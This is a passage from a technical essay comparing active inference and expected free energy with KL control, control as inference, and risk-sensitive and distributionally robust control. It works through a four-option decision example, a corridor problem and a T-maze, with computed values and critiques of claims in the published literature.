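Now define the *desirability* of a state as z(x) = exp(−v(x)) and take exponentials:

z(x) = exp(−c(x)) Σ p(x'|x) z(x')

The equation no longer contains a minimum. It only multiplies the unknown values of z by known numbers and adds the results, so it is linear and ordinary matrix methods can solve it.

Take a short corridor with a goal at one end, position 1 next to the goal and position 2 against the far wall. Each step that starts away from the goal costs 1. Without control, the system moves from position 1 to the goal or to position 2 with equal probability, and from position 2 it always moves back to position 1. Desirability at the goal is 1, so:

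z₁ = 0.368 × (0.5 + 0.5 z₂)

z₂ = 0.368 × z₁

The solution is z₁ = 0.197 and z₂ = 0.073, which correspond to total costs of 1.62 and 2.62. From position 1, the best controller moves to the goal with probability 0.93. Moving there with certainty would give a total cost of 1.69, and using no control would give an average total cost of 3.

Todorov's 2009 paper shows that solving the whole problem takes about as much computing as half a step of policy iteration, a standard iterative method. The equation stays linear for total, average and finite-horizon costs, but not if the controller discounts future costs. Problems with a fixed list of actions don't fit the framework directly, though Todorov found good approximations. In one problem about when to repair a machine, the approximate solution performed 0.9% worse than the optimum, while random choices performed 64% worse.

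Kappen's version is for continuous time and penalises the square of the controller's push instead of a KL divergence. Todorov later showed that the two penalties are the same, because a push of size m shifts a Gaussian with variance σ² by m, and the KL divergence is then m²/(2σ²). The same push is therefore penalised less where the noise is larger. Kappen had to assume this relation between the penalty and the noise to make his equation linear. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) describes the later development of his approach, including methods for robot learning.

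In one of Kappen's examples, a particle drifts towards a wall with narrow gaps at +1 and −1. With noise of unit variance, the best controller steers towards the middle until one unit of time before the wall, and only then aims for a gap. At position 0.5, the best push is −0.13 when two units of time remain and +0.52 when half a unit remains. Without noise, the best controller would aim for the nearer gap from the start. Writers on active inference often associate keeping options open with curiosity, but this controller already observes everything, and it delays its choice because the noise may carry the particle part of the way to a gap.

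### The link with the risk term

To apply KL control to the four options, treat the outcomes as next states, let the cost of an outcome be −ln C(o), and let a win and a loss be equally probable under the passive dynamics. If q is the predicted outcome distribution of an option, the objective is

E[−ln C(o)] + E[ln q(o) − ln ½] = E[ln (q(o) / C(o))] + ln 2

The first term on the right is the risk term, D[q ‖ C]. With K outcomes instead of two, the constant is ln K.

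| Option | Expected cost | Divergence from passive dynamics | KL-control objective | Risk term | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEST | 0.837 | 0 | 0.837 | 0.144 | 0.469 |
| COIN | 0.837 | 0 | 0.837 | 0.144 | 0.837 |
| STEADY | 0.562 | 0.131 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.562 |
| SURE | 0.288 | 0.693 | 0.981 | 0.288 | 0.288 |

A controller free to choose any distribution would choose the preference distribution, (0.75, 0.25). STEADY offers this distribution and scores best, while SURE, which has the lowest expected free energy, scores worst.

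The preference distribution is the target only because the passive dynamics are uniform. Suppose the agent would win 20% of the time without control. The target is then proportional to 0.2 × 0.75 for a win and 0.8 × 0.25 for a loss, which gives a win a probability of 0.43. TEST and COIN now have the lowest and therefore best score, 1.060, followed by STEADY at 1.263 and SURE at 1.897. The KL-control objective is still a divergence plus a constant, but comparing it with active inference requires multiplying the preferences by the passive dynamics first.

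Active inference once used this objective. In *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) define the value of a policy as minus the KL divergence of likely outcomes from desired ones, and call this KL control. They split the value into expected utility and the entropy of outcomes, and argue that the entropy gives the agent a drive to explore. They suggest this drive might explain why people appreciate variety more in chocolate bars than in cars, since the utilities of different chocolate bars are closer together. However, the drive is towards variety rather than information, so with flat preferences their agent would rate TEST and COIN as equally good and SURE as worst.

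### Matching preferences or maximising reward

The KL controller chooses STEADY over SURE because entropy rises steeply as an outcome stops being certain. Lowering the chance of a win from 1 to 0.99 raises the expected cost by only 0.011 nats but the entropy by 0.056. A KL controller that can choose any win rate will therefore always accept some losses, unless its preference for winning is infinitely strong.

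Millidge and colleagues used this in 2021 to explain probability matching. In the task described earlier, with options that pay off 90% and 10% of the time, their explanation works only if the preference distribution assigns a probability of 0.82 to winning and the person scores a mixture of choices as a whole. If the person scores each option separately, the better one has a divergence of 0.025 from that preference and the worse one 1.238, so someone who picks the lower score never chooses the worse option.

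Other objectives can produce the same behaviour. Someone who earns 1 for each payoff and chooses options with probability proportional to exp(expected reward/τ) also splits 90 to 10 when τ is 0.364. This rule follows from an entropy bonus on actions, with no target for outcomes. Changing the payoffs would separate the explanations. If the options paid off 70% and 30% of the time, matching would mean choosing the better one 70% of the time. The entropy-bonus rule predicts 75%, and the divergence objective predicts 100% because even the better option pays off less often than the target of 0.82. Neither objective would fit people who matched in both tasks, unless its settings changed between tasks.

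Millidge and colleagues concede that matching earns less reward in a fixed environment, but suggest that the extra exploration could compensate in a changing one. In the 90/10 task, a matcher wins 82% of the time instead of 90%, but would notice if the worse option improved. That may well be worthwhile sometimes, but the divergence objective doesn't account for how likely a change is, so it would produce the same amount of exploration in a task where nothing ever changed.

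Lowering the preference temperature τ restores reward maximisation. If the preference for each outcome is proportional to exp(r/τ), with a reward r of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, a preference of 0.75 for a win corresponds to τ = 0.91. As τ falls, the penalty for losing grows while the entropy stays the same. SURE overtakes TEST and COIN on the risk term when τ drops below 0.72, and overtakes STEADY below 0.44, where the preference for a win is about 0.90.

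Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2023) prove a general version in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*. As τ approaches zero, any sequence of actions that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward among the available sequences, provided the agent knows the dynamics and infers exactly. An agent that can react to what happens along the way may need a different planning scheme to do as well as possible, but that is separate from the choice of objective. The result holds only in the limit. At exactly τ = 0, every option that might lose has infinite expected free energy, so the agent could not tell STEADY from COIN.

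When several action sequences earn the same reward, in the limit, the agent favours those with high entropy of future states and low ambiguity. It doesn't follow, as Da Costa and colleagues conclude, that the agent picks the sequences whose observations are most informative. Their preferences are over states, and none of the four options changes the condition, so the options would tie on both reward and state entropy. The agent would then choose SURE for its low ambiguity, as it did with flat preferences over states. With preferences over outcomes, ties do go to the option with the larger information gain.

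### When expected free energy reduces to KL control

Expected free energy is the risk term plus ambiguity, so with uniform passive dynamics and two outcomes:

expected free energy = KL-control objective + ambiguity − ln 2

As with any divergence objective, the two rankings agree if ambiguity is the same for every option, for example when the agent observes the state directly and ambiguity is zero. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) states that active inference and KL control are equivalent in this case.

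In a problem with several steps, the equivalence also requires the agent to compare whole sequences of states with its preferences. Da Costa and colleagues define expected free energy this way, but note that adding up separate divergences for each step can save computation in practice. The step-by-step sum is 0.288 both for two independent tosses of COIN and for a single toss whose result counts twice. Over the whole sequence, the divergence is 0.288 for the independent tosses and 0.981 for the repeated result, because the second outcome adds cross-entropy relative to the preferences but no entropy. KL control would penalise the repeated result, while an agent using the step-by-step sum would be indifferent.

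The agents also differ in what they can choose. Todorov's controller can pick any next-state distribution that the passive dynamics allow, whereas an active inference agent usually has to choose from a list of actions. If none of them produces the ideal distribution, q*, the agent has to score each action against that target.

When the agent cannot observe the state, KL control ranks TEST and COIN equally, while the ambiguity term in expected free energy favours TEST. Extending a KL objective to hidden states doesn't have this effect. *Fully probabilistic control design* (Kárný and Guy, 2006) makes such an extension, with a controller that compares the joint distribution of states, observations and inputs with an ideal one. If the ideal is to win three times in four whatever the condition, with the two conditions still equally probable, TEST diverges from it by 0.512 and COIN by only 0.144.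 TEST is penalised for its information gain because its result depends on the condition, whereas the ideal result does not.

Over several steps, TEST might still be worthwhile for Kárný and Guy's controller. The controller bases its later inputs on what it has observed, so the result of TEST could help it get closer to the ideal later. Information would then have value as a means to an end, without a separate term for it.

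### Three penalties with one formula

"KL-regularised" can describe a penalty on actions, on dynamics, or on outcomes relative to preferences. All three penalties have the form D[q ‖ p], but q and p are different distributions in each. To see how much this matters, suppose an agent picks one of the four options at random by default, which gives it a 0.6875 chance of a win. The table shows the penalty for always choosing a particular option instead.

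| Option | Penalty on actions | Penalty on dynamics | Penalty relative to preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEST | 1.386 | 0.076 | 0.144 |
| COIN | 1.386 | 0.076 | 0.144 |
| STEADY | 1.386 | 0.009 | 0 |
| SURE | 1.386 | 0.375 | 0.288 |

The penalty on actions measures how far the agent's choice is from random. It is ln 4 for every option, because always choosing the same option is equally far from random whichever option it is. The penalty on dynamics measures how far the resulting chance of a win is from 0.6875. Both penalties need a separate cost to represent the agent's goals. The penalty relative to preferences measures how far the chance of a win is from the desired 0.75, so it already includes the goals, and adding an expected cost would count them twice.

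*Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning* uses the penalty on actions, with random choice as the reference. The penalty is then ln(number of actions) minus the entropy of the agent's choices, so the agent is rewarded for being unpredictable. Its best policy chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(−expected cost), as the earlier agent without epistemic priors did. SURE remains the most probable choice, at 0.343, which it is not in KL control. TEST has no advantage over COIN, and Millidge and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that this kind of random exploration is too slow when there are very many possible actions.

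This bonus is computed over actions, not outcomes, so it also depends on how the designer lists the actions. With ten more copies of COIN on the list, the agent would choose some version of COIN 73% of the time, up from 20%, even though the available outcomes and each option's penalty relative to preferences would be unchanged.

*Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) combines the penalties on actions and dynamics in one problem and gives each its own weight. In this version, the altered dynamics are hypothetical and the controller cannot bring them about. The penalty on them leads to risk-sensitive control. The linear Bellman equation reappears when the two weights are equal.

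They also show that repeating the optimisation, each time using the previous policy as the new reference, leads back to the original problem, which has no penalty on actions. In the four-option example, the probability of SURE rises from 0.343 after one round to 0.446 after two and 0.932 after ten. A designer can therefore recover reward maximisation without lowering the temperature, although ten rounds have the same effect here as dividing the temperature by ten.

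The KL penalty often used in training language models applies to actions. Training maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence of the model from a reference copy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The optimal model gives each response a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(reward/β). The penalty keeps the model close to what the reference model would have written, and the objective includes no reward for gaining information.

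### Control as inference

The linear equation for desirability has the same form as an equation for estimation. In work on the relationship between control and estimation, Todorov considers the probability r(x) of all the measurements still to come, given the current state x. With y as the current measurement, it obeys

r(x) = p(y|x) Σ p(x'|x) r(x')

This is the equation for z, with p(y|x) in place of exp(−c(x)). Planning is therefore like inferring which states produced a series of imaginary measurements that are more probable in states with lower c(x).

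*Control as inference* builds on this idea. It adds a variable to the agent's model that records whether each step is "optimal". A step is optimal with probability exp(r), where the reward r is never positive. The agent assumes that every step is optimal and infers its actions from that assumption. Millidge and colleagues (2020) add the condition that the agent can influence states only through its actions. Without this condition, the agent may assume that random outcomes will go in its favour, which leads to risk-seeking behaviour.

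Active inference instead puts the goals into the biased model, where TEST wins 75% of the time. Control as inference leaves the prediction for TEST at 50% and assigns a probability of being "optimal" to each outcome, 0.75 for a win and 0.25 for a loss. Millidge and colleagues consider this separation an advantage because the agent keeps an accurate model of its environment, while active inference "contaminates" the model with goals. This objection applies less to an agent that plans with expected free energy, because it still averages over its plain predictions, so preferring to win does not make it expect TEST to win more often.

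When the state is hidden, the objective that Millidge and colleagues derive for a fixed plan under control as inference is the expected cost plus ambiguity. They conclude that control as inference penalises ambiguity and active inference does not, while active inference rewards information gain and control as inference does not. But expected free energy can be written as the risk term plus ambiguity, so it penalises ambiguity as well. Subtracting one objective from the other shows the actual difference:

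control as inference = expected free energy + H(o)

With the same costs as before, control as inference gives 1.162 for TEST, 1.530 for COIN, 1.125 for STEADY and 0.288 for SURE. It ranks TEST ahead of COIN by 0.368, the same margin as under expected free energy. So the claim by Millidge and colleagues that control as inference allows only random exploration is too strong when states are hidden, because the method can distinguish an informative option from a noisy one if their outcomes are equally hard to predict. It has no reward for outcome entropy to offset the ambiguity of TEST, so it ranks STEADY slightly ahead of TEST, whereas expected free energy ranks TEST ahead of STEADY.

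In the fully observed problems where researchers usually apply control as inference, ambiguity is zero and the objective is expected cost plus a penalty on actions. If the reference is random choice, this is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Millidge and colleagues show that active inference can reproduce it by putting the goals in the agent's model of its sensors, p(o|s), instead of in its preferences over outcomes. The agent then no longer has a sensor model for inferring the hidden state. In the example, it could use a win on TEST as a sign of success but not as evidence for condition A.

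## How it compares with risk-sensitive control

Paying 1 every time and paying 0 or 2 on a coin toss have the same expected cost, but few people would treat them alike. Risk-sensitive control replaces the plain average with one that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, or to good ones. An agent minimising expected free energy is mostly not sensitive to risk in this way, although Da Costa and colleagues claim that it is. Much of the confusion comes from the word "risk".

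### The exponential criterion

In 1972, Howard and Matheson proposed averaging the exponential of the cost instead of the cost itself:

J(η) = (1/η) ln E[exp(η × cost)]

The logarithm and the division by η turn the result back into units of cost, so a guaranteed cost of 0.9 has a J of 0.9 whatever η is. For a gamble, J is the *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed cost that the agent considers as bad as the gamble. Jacobson applied the criterion to linear systems with Gaussian noise in 1973 and related it to games against an opponent. Whittle later extended it to systems that the controller observes imperfectly.

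For small η, a series expansion gives:

J(η) = E[cost] + (η/2) × variance of cost + smaller terms

An agent with positive η is averse to variability, and one with negative η seeks it. As η approaches zero, only the expected cost remains. (Papers that apply the criterion to rewards have the opposite sign, so their risk-averse agents have a negative parameter.)

To apply this to the four options, let the cost of an outcome be −ln C(o), which is 0.288 for a win and 1.386 for a loss. The table adds a fifth option, FEE, which has a cost of exactly 0.9.

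| Option | J at η = −1 | Expected cost (η → 0) | J at η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEST | 0.693 | 0.837 | 0.981 |
| COIN | 0.693 | 0.837 | 0.981 |
| STEADY | 0.470 | 0.562 | 0.693 |
| SURE | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| FEE | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A risk-seeking or risk-neutral agent prefers COIN to FEE, but an agent with η = 1 prefers FEE. The preference changes at an η of about 0.42. The ranking of the original four options is the same at every η. Only two costs are possible across those options, and J always rises with the chance of the higher one, so every agent ranks them by how often they win. SURE always comes first, and TEST is never ahead of COIN. Expected free energy ranks TEST ahead of STEADY, but J doesn't give that ranking at any η.

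The mean and variance alone give 0.988 for COIN at η = 1, close to the exact 0.981. For STEADY they give 0.675 instead of the exact 0.693, because its costs are skewed, with losses much rarer than wins. In *Beyond Expectation*, Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026) criticise objectives that use only the mean and variance for missing such higher-order effects.

They also distinguish two versions of the criterion that differ when an agent discounts the future. The *static* version applies the exponential once, to the whole discounted total. The *nested* version applies it at every step and discounts the result, which makes planning much easier. Suppose the agent uses COIN one step from now and discounts by half. At η = 1, the discounted average is 0.418, the static value is 0.456 and the nested value is 0.490, so the nested agent is more averse to the same gamble.

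Learning J from experience is awkward because the logarithm of a sample average is a biased estimate. Jonnalagadda and colleagues instead use a bound that relies on a learned model of the transitions. By their analysis, once that model matches the real transitions, the method does ordinary risk-neutral learning on a reward shifted by the transitions' entropy. Their values are multiplied by a risk parameter, which is negative for a risk-averse agent. Dividing by this parameter turns the shift into a bonus for noisy transitions, when a risk-averse agent should receive a penalty. This matters less in nearly deterministic tasks.

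### Playing against an opponent

The exponential criterion has a second form, in which somebody else changes the odds. Arslan, Theodorou and Tsiotras (2014), in *Information-Theoretic Stochastic Optimal Control via Incremental Sampling-based Algorithms*, derive it in two steps. Let p be the agent's predicted distribution and q any alternative. Rewrite the average under p as an average under q, then use the fact that the log of an average is never less than the average of the log:

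ln E_p[exp(η × cost)] = ln E_q[(p/q) exp(η × cost)] ≥ η E_q[cost] − D[q ‖ p]

Dividing by η gives a lower bound on J if η is positive and an upper bound if it is negative. The best choice of q makes the bound exact:

J(η) = max over q of { E_q[cost] − (1/η) D[q ‖ p] } for η > 0

J(η) = min over q of { E_q[cost] + (1/|η|) D[q ‖ p] } for η < 0

In both cases the best q is proportional to p × exp(η × cost).

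A risk-averse agent therefore behaves as if an opponent could worsen the odds but incurred a penalty for each nat of divergence from the original odds. For COIN at η = 1, the opponent raises the chance of a loss from 0.5 to 0.75. This raises the expected cost to 1.112, and subtracting the penalty of 0.131 gives 0.981. At η = −1, the agent behaves as if a helper raised the chance of a win to 0.75. The expected cost falls to 0.562, and adding the penalty of 0.131 gives 0.693.

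This form shows why risk aversion protects against a wrong model. If the true probabilities are within a divergence ε of the predicted ones, the expected cost is at most J + ε/η. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022) use the same inequality to bound the probability of a poor total reward. They trained agents to balance a pole of length 0.5 on a cart and tested them with lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. The risk-neutral agent's performance fell substantially when the length changed, while agents trained with the exponential criterion were more robust.

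*Distributionally robust control* sets a fixed limit on the opponent's divergence instead of penalizing it. Bhole and colleagues describe risk-sensitive control as a soft version of this method, since every limit implies some penalty. But the η that matches a given limit usually differs between options, so the two methods can rank them differently. At η = 1, the opponent uses 0.131 nats on COIN and 0.144 on STEADY. With a limit of 0.131 nats for each, the worst expected costs are 1.112 for COIN and 0.824 for STEADY.

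Neither method offers any protection with SURE. The agent gives a loss zero probability there, so any q that allows a loss has infinite divergence. Bhole and colleagues note more generally that risk-sensitive control and ordinary control are the same if the dynamics are deterministic. That is reasonable if the agent really knows the outcome. But if the agent is overconfident, the opponent still cannot change its prediction that a loss is impossible, which is the prediction that most needs checking.

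### The link with KL control

The η = −1 value of COIN, 0.693, is also the minimum of the KL-control objective in the previous section, where a win and a loss were equally probable without control. The two values must agree because this minimum is −ln Z, where Z is the average of exp(−cost) under the passive dynamics, so it equals J(−1) for the uncontrolled system.

The same holds over many steps. In the corridor example, applying J(−1) to the cost of an uncontrolled walk from position 1 gives 1.62, which is also the total cost under the best KL controller. The optimal value of a KL-control problem is therefore the value a risk-seeking agent would put on leaving the system uncontrolled.

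The KL controller, however, actually changes the odds and incurs a KL penalty for doing so, whereas the risk-seeking agent only evaluates its options as if the odds were better. The two objectives also rank the options differently, since KL control puts SURE last.

### Is active inference averse to risk?

In 2020, Da Costa and colleagues wrote that the risk term underwrites KL control and, in economics, leads to risk-sensitive policies. The claim about KL control is right under the conditions in the previous section. They also use "Bayesian risk" for the expected cost. "Risk" can therefore mean a divergence from preferences, an average loss or the variability of a loss. The "risk" in risk-sensitive control is the last of these.

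Gaussian outcomes separate the meanings clearly. Suppose the preference distribution has mean 0 and variance 1, so the cost is o²/2 plus a constant, which we can drop. The agent chooses between outcomes with mean 0 and variance v:

risk term = ½ (v − 1 − ln v)

J(η) = −(1/2η) ln(1 − ηv), as long as ηv is below 1

| Variance of outcomes | Risk term | Expected cost | J at η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
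| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.097 | 0.25 | 0.288 |

The risk term is lowest when the outcomes have the same spread as the preferences. The values in the other two columns are lower for the smaller spread, and risk aversion widens the gap between the options from 0.25 to 0.405. Even a risk-seeking agent with η = −0.5 would choose the smaller spread here, because it lowers the average cost so much. At a variance of 2, J(0.5) is infinite, while the risk term is only 0.153.

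If anything, the risk term favours variability, since it rewards entropy in the outcomes. An agent minimising only this term would choose COIN over any fee above 0.144, which is COIN's risk term, although COIN costs 0.837 on average and never less than 0.288. No risk-seeking agent would choose COIN over a fee below 0.288, because J never falls below the cost of the best outcome.

An agent minimising expected free energy does not share this attraction to noise. For options that provide no information, expected free energy is the expected cost, so the agent is neutral to variability in the cost. Expected free energy and the exponential criterion therefore agree as η approaches zero, provided every option has the same information gain. They also agree when every outcome is certain.

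In 2024, Da Costa and colleagues made the stronger claim, in a table, that expected free energy is risk-averse and that expected reward plus information gain is not. The two objectives are the same when preferences are over outcomes, so the table cannot be right in that case. Their paper uses preferences over states, and illustrates the difference with a T-shaped maze.

One of the two top arms of the maze pays $1,000 for each time step the agent spends there, and the other costs $1,000. The agent starts in the middle with two moves and does not know which arm is which. It can first go to the bottom, where a cue identifies the good arm, and then collect $1,000 for certain. Or it can try a top arm at once. If that arm is the good one, the agent stays and ends with $2,000. If not, it switches and ends with nothing. Both plans earn $1,000 on average. Da Costa and colleagues say an active inference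 agent will go to the cue, because trying a top arm first risks losing $1,000.

Their own formula does not give this result. In the example, log preferences equal rewards up to a constant, so the two plans have the same average log preference. They also have the same entropy, because each has two equally probable paths, and neither has any ambiguity, because the state determines what the agent observes. The plans therefore tie exactly. If the agent scores only the first move, even staying in the middle ties, because an observation that is always the same has no ambiguity either.

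A risk-averse agent would go to the cue for any positive η. With η at 0.001 per dollar, the gamble is worth $566 to the agent, and the cue is worth $1,000.

Da Costa and colleagues concede that an agent maximising reward plus information would also choose the cue if the designer scored the loss as −1,001 instead of −1,000. Expected free energy needs the same kind of adjustment, although they count it as an advantage that it needs none. An agent minimising expected free energy can be averse to risk in money if its log preferences make large losses more than proportionally bad, which is how expected utility theory has always represented risk aversion. Da Costa and colleagues recommend the objective for work such as robot-assisted surgery partly because of its risk aversion, but a designer who relied on that would have to put the aversion into the preferences.

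Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, connects active inference with risk-sensitive control by another route. With exact inference, his formula is:

expected free energy = H(o) − expected information gain

The entropy appears because he uses the agent's predicted outcomes where most papers use its preferences. He argues that if the outcomes are rewards, an agent that minimises this quantity will favour actions that make the rewards less variable.

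The right-hand side is the ambiguity. It is zero for SURE, but it would also be zero for an option that always lost. Entropy is also a poor measure of financial variability because it ignores the size of the outcomes. A fair gamble between gaining $1 and gaining $2 has the same entropy as one between gaining $1 million and losing $1 million.

Gershman also considers the more common reading, where the log preference acts as a utility, and calls it "potentially just Bayesian decision theory in disguise". On that reading, his formula has no entropy term and the argument for risk sensitivity no longer applies. He also says that if the policy fully determines the observations, minimising expected free energy is the same as maximising information gain. With discrete outcomes this is true but trivial, because the agent gains no information from an outcome it can predict with certainty.

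### Separate settings for actions and outcomes

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, fit several of these methods into one formula. They treat a decision as a change from a prior distribution to a new one, and charge for the information that the change requires. In a sequence of actions and outcomes, each step can have its own parameter β:

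value = (1/β) ln E[exp(β × (reward + value of next step))]

The average is over the prior for that step. When the step is an action, β represents the agent's resources for choosing well. With β = 0 the agent acts from habit, and with infinite β it always finds the best action. Ortega and Braun compare this to drawing numbered balls from an urn and keeping the highest, where β corresponds to the number of draws. When the step is an outcome, β represents the agent's trust in its model. With β = 0 the agent accepts the model's probabilities, and with negative β it expects worse outcomes than they imply.

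| Method | β for actions | β for outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| KL control | Positive and finite | The same as for actions |
| Ordinary optimal control | Infinite | 0 |
| Risk-sensitive control | Infinite | Any value except 0 |
| Robust control | Infinite | Minus infinity |

In the KL-control row, the next state counts as the agent's choice, so there are no separate outcomes to distrust. At the other extreme, robust control assumes the worst possible outcome. *Thermodynamics* states these results for rewards, so β for outcomes is −η. A companion paper, *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (2012), shows how to vary the temperature between parts of a decision tree.

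Bhole and colleagues make the same separation with two weights, one on departures from a reference policy and one on departures from the real dynamics. The policy weight must be positive, while the dynamics weight equals −η and can have either sign. The linear Bellman equation requires equal weights, so both must be positive and η must be negative. When the controller cannot choose the random outcomes itself, the linear version, which is the easiest to solve, is therefore always risk-seeking, and a designer who needs a cautious controller cannot use it.

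*Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) derives the same family from control as inference. It replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, a generalisation with an adjustable order, which it sets to 1 + η. The best policy then chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(−J(η)). In the four-option example, the probability of SURE is 0.375 at η = 1, 0.343 as η approaches zero, and 0.316 as η approaches −1. The recursion of Bhole and colleagues gives the same policy when the weight on the policy is 1 and the reference is uniform.

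The approach is attractive in practice because standard reinforcement-learning algorithms need only minor changes to become risk-sensitive. Ito and Kashima also prove that adding the risk parameter η to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning makes no difference when the dynamics are deterministic, even though the policy is random.

### Optimistic inference

The policy at the η = −1 limit is exactly what an agent gets by applying Bayes' rule to its own choice, if it starts with no leaning towards any option and assumes that its result will be optimal. Under control as inference, a win was "optimal" with probability 0.75 and a loss with probability 0.25, so the chance of an optimal result is 0.5 for TEST and COIN, 0.625 for STEADY and 0.75 for SURE. Bayes' rule then gives choice probabilities of 0.211 for TEST and COIN, 0.263 for STEADY and 0.316 for SURE.

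The same inference changes the agent's beliefs about luck. If the agent chose COIN and the result was optimal, the probability that it won is 0.75. The agent gets this number by assuming success and reasoning backwards, and the coin's actual odds are unchanged.

Such optimism is harmless in the four-option example, but it can lead to much higher costs in other problems. A gamble that costs nothing one time in a hundred and 10 otherwise has an average cost of 9.9, but its J(−1) is 4.60, so the optimistic agent would choose it over a certain cost of 5.

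According to Bhole and colleagues, the risk-neutral policy with an entropy bonus and the optimistic policy both come from matching the agent's behaviour to the same target, the distribution of actions and outcomes given success. Putting the agent's behaviour first in the KL divergence produces the risk-neutral policy, which gives SURE a probability of 0.343. Putting the target first produces the optimistic policy, which gives it 0.316. Anyone who claims that control "is" inference should therefore specify which divergence they minimise.

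### Optimism as a way to explore

Ito and Kashima point out that risk-seeking policies can help an agent balance exploration and exploitation. In the example so far, a negative η makes TEST and COIN equally attractive, which doesn't help the agent learn anything. The result changes if the agent is optimistic only about what it could learn. Brendan O'Donoghue's K-learning, a reinforcement-learning method, does this by applying a risk-seeking criterion to the agent's uncertainty about the value of its actions.

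Averaging the cost of TEST within each condition gives 0.398 in A and 1.276 in B. Applying the exponential criterion only to the uncertainty about the condition then gives 0.743 at η = −1, while COIN stays at 0.837 because its expected cost is the same in both conditions. TEST now beats COIN, and when η is below about −4 it also beats STEADY. Expected free energy gives the same ranking, but here no information term is needed.

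The two objectives still reward different things, because optimism favours uncertainty only when it could lead to a lower cost. If a win and a loss had the same cost, the condition would not affect the cost, so optimism about the condition would give TEST no advantage. Expected free energy would still reward TEST for the 0.368 nats of information it provides.

With η = 1, the same calculation gives TEST a value of 0.931, which is worse than COIN. This resembles the Ellsberg paradox, in which people avoid bets with unknown odds. Ortega and Braun model that behaviour as a degree of pessimism about the model. Economists call it *ambiguity aversion*, but "ambiguity" has a different meaning in active inference. An agent that minimises ambiguity in that sense chooses TEST over COIN, whereas a person who is ambiguity-averse in the economists' sense avoids TEST.

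### Robust versions of free energy

*Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making* (Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues, including Friston, 2025) makes free energy minimisation explicitly robust. The agent minimises the worst-case free energy over all environments within a set KL divergence of its model of the environment. Free energy here is the divergence of what will happen from a generative model, plus an expected loss. The generative model can encode the agent's goal, in which case the divergence acts as the risk term.

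The agent finds the policy in two stages. For each action, it first computes the highest free energy that any allowed environment could produce, which requires a search over only one number. It then gives each action a probability that falls exponentially as this worst-case free energy rises. The paper uses "ambiguity" in yet another sense, to mean doubt about the model.

They tested the method on small wheeled robots that had to reach a destination without hitting obstacles. The robots learned their model from position data that the researchers had deliberately biased. The robots reached the goal in every experiment with the robust method, but without it they crashed unless the shortest path was clear. This is convincing evidence that the method can compensate for a biased model in a simple task. The experiments provide little evidence about exploration, because the robots chose each action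 without looking further ahead and the objective has no separate term for information.

*Learning-Based Robust Control* (Jesawada, Russo and colleagues, 2026) combines the approach with maximum diffusion learning so that a robot can learn the dynamics and rewards while staying robust to its uncertainty about them. Maximum diffusion learning generalises maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

The doubt can also apply to the generative model instead of the environment. Shafiei, Rodrigues and Russo (2026) treat this case in *Free-Energy Minimizing Policies Under Generative Model Ambiguity* and demonstrate it on a simulated pendulum. If the generative model encodes a goal, the agent guards against that goal being slightly wrong. The table applies both kinds of doubt to the four-option example, with the preference distribution as the goal, no other loss and a budget of 0.1 nats.

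| Option | Worst case if the environment is in doubt | Worst case if the goal is in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| TEST and COIN | 0.485 | 0.625 |
| STEADY | 0.100 | 0.137 |
| SURE | 0.288 | 0.610 |

SURE stays at 0.288 when there is doubt about the environment, because the opponent cannot change a certain outcome. The worst case for STEADY always equals the budget, so SURE becomes the best option once the budget exceeds 0.288. In this case, robustness does turn an agent that matches preferences into one that prefers certainty.

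Doubt about the goal has the opposite effect on SURE. The opponent can lower the target for winning from 0.75 to 0.54, which is far from an option that always wins. With STEADY, the opponent can move the target in either direction. Lowering it to 0.54 gives a divergence of 0.091, and raising it to 0.92 gives 0.137. Each is the largest divergence the opponent can reach in that direction, so a search that starts on the wrong side will stop at the smaller value. Shafiei and colleagues therefore need a more elaborate algorithm in the 2026 paper than the search over one number that was enough when only the environment was in doubt.

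## Setting how much reward a unit of information is worth

Expected free energy adds reward and information together, so it needs a rate at which to exchange them. That rate is the preference temperature τ. Suppose a win brings a reward of ln 3, or 1.099, and a loss brings nothing. With preferences proportional to exp(r/τ), a τ of 1 gives the usual preference of 0.75 for a win. (The section on KL control used a reward of 1 for a win, which is why the same preference corresponded to τ = 0.91 there.) Multiplying expected free energy by τ puts everything in units of reward:

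τ × expected free energy = constant − expected reward − τ × expected information gain

The agent therefore treats one nat as worth τ units of reward. At τ = 1, the information from TEST is worth 0.368 units of reward, about a third of a win, so TEST scores the same as an uninformative option that wins 83.5% of the time.

As τ rises, TEST overtakes STEADY at 0.75 and SURE at 1.49. Above 1.49, the agent gives up a certain win for an even chance of one, to gain knowledge it will never use. At τ = 1.49, the preference for a win is 0.68. A modeller who lowered the preference from 0.75 to 0.67 might think this only made the agent like winning slightly less, but it would also raise how much reward a unit of information is worth, enough to change the agent's choice.

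A designer can easily change the rate by accident. If they start recording rewards in cents instead of dollars and leave τ unchanged, information becomes worth a hundredth of what it was.

### What the agent could earn from the information

Economists price information by what it lets someone do. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, takes the definition from Howard's 1966 work: the **value of information** is the reward a decision-maker would give up to have an uncertainty resolved. Raiffa and Schlaifer treat the case where the observation resolves it only partly:

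value of information = E[best expected reward given the outcome] − best expected reward without it

It is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore the outcome.

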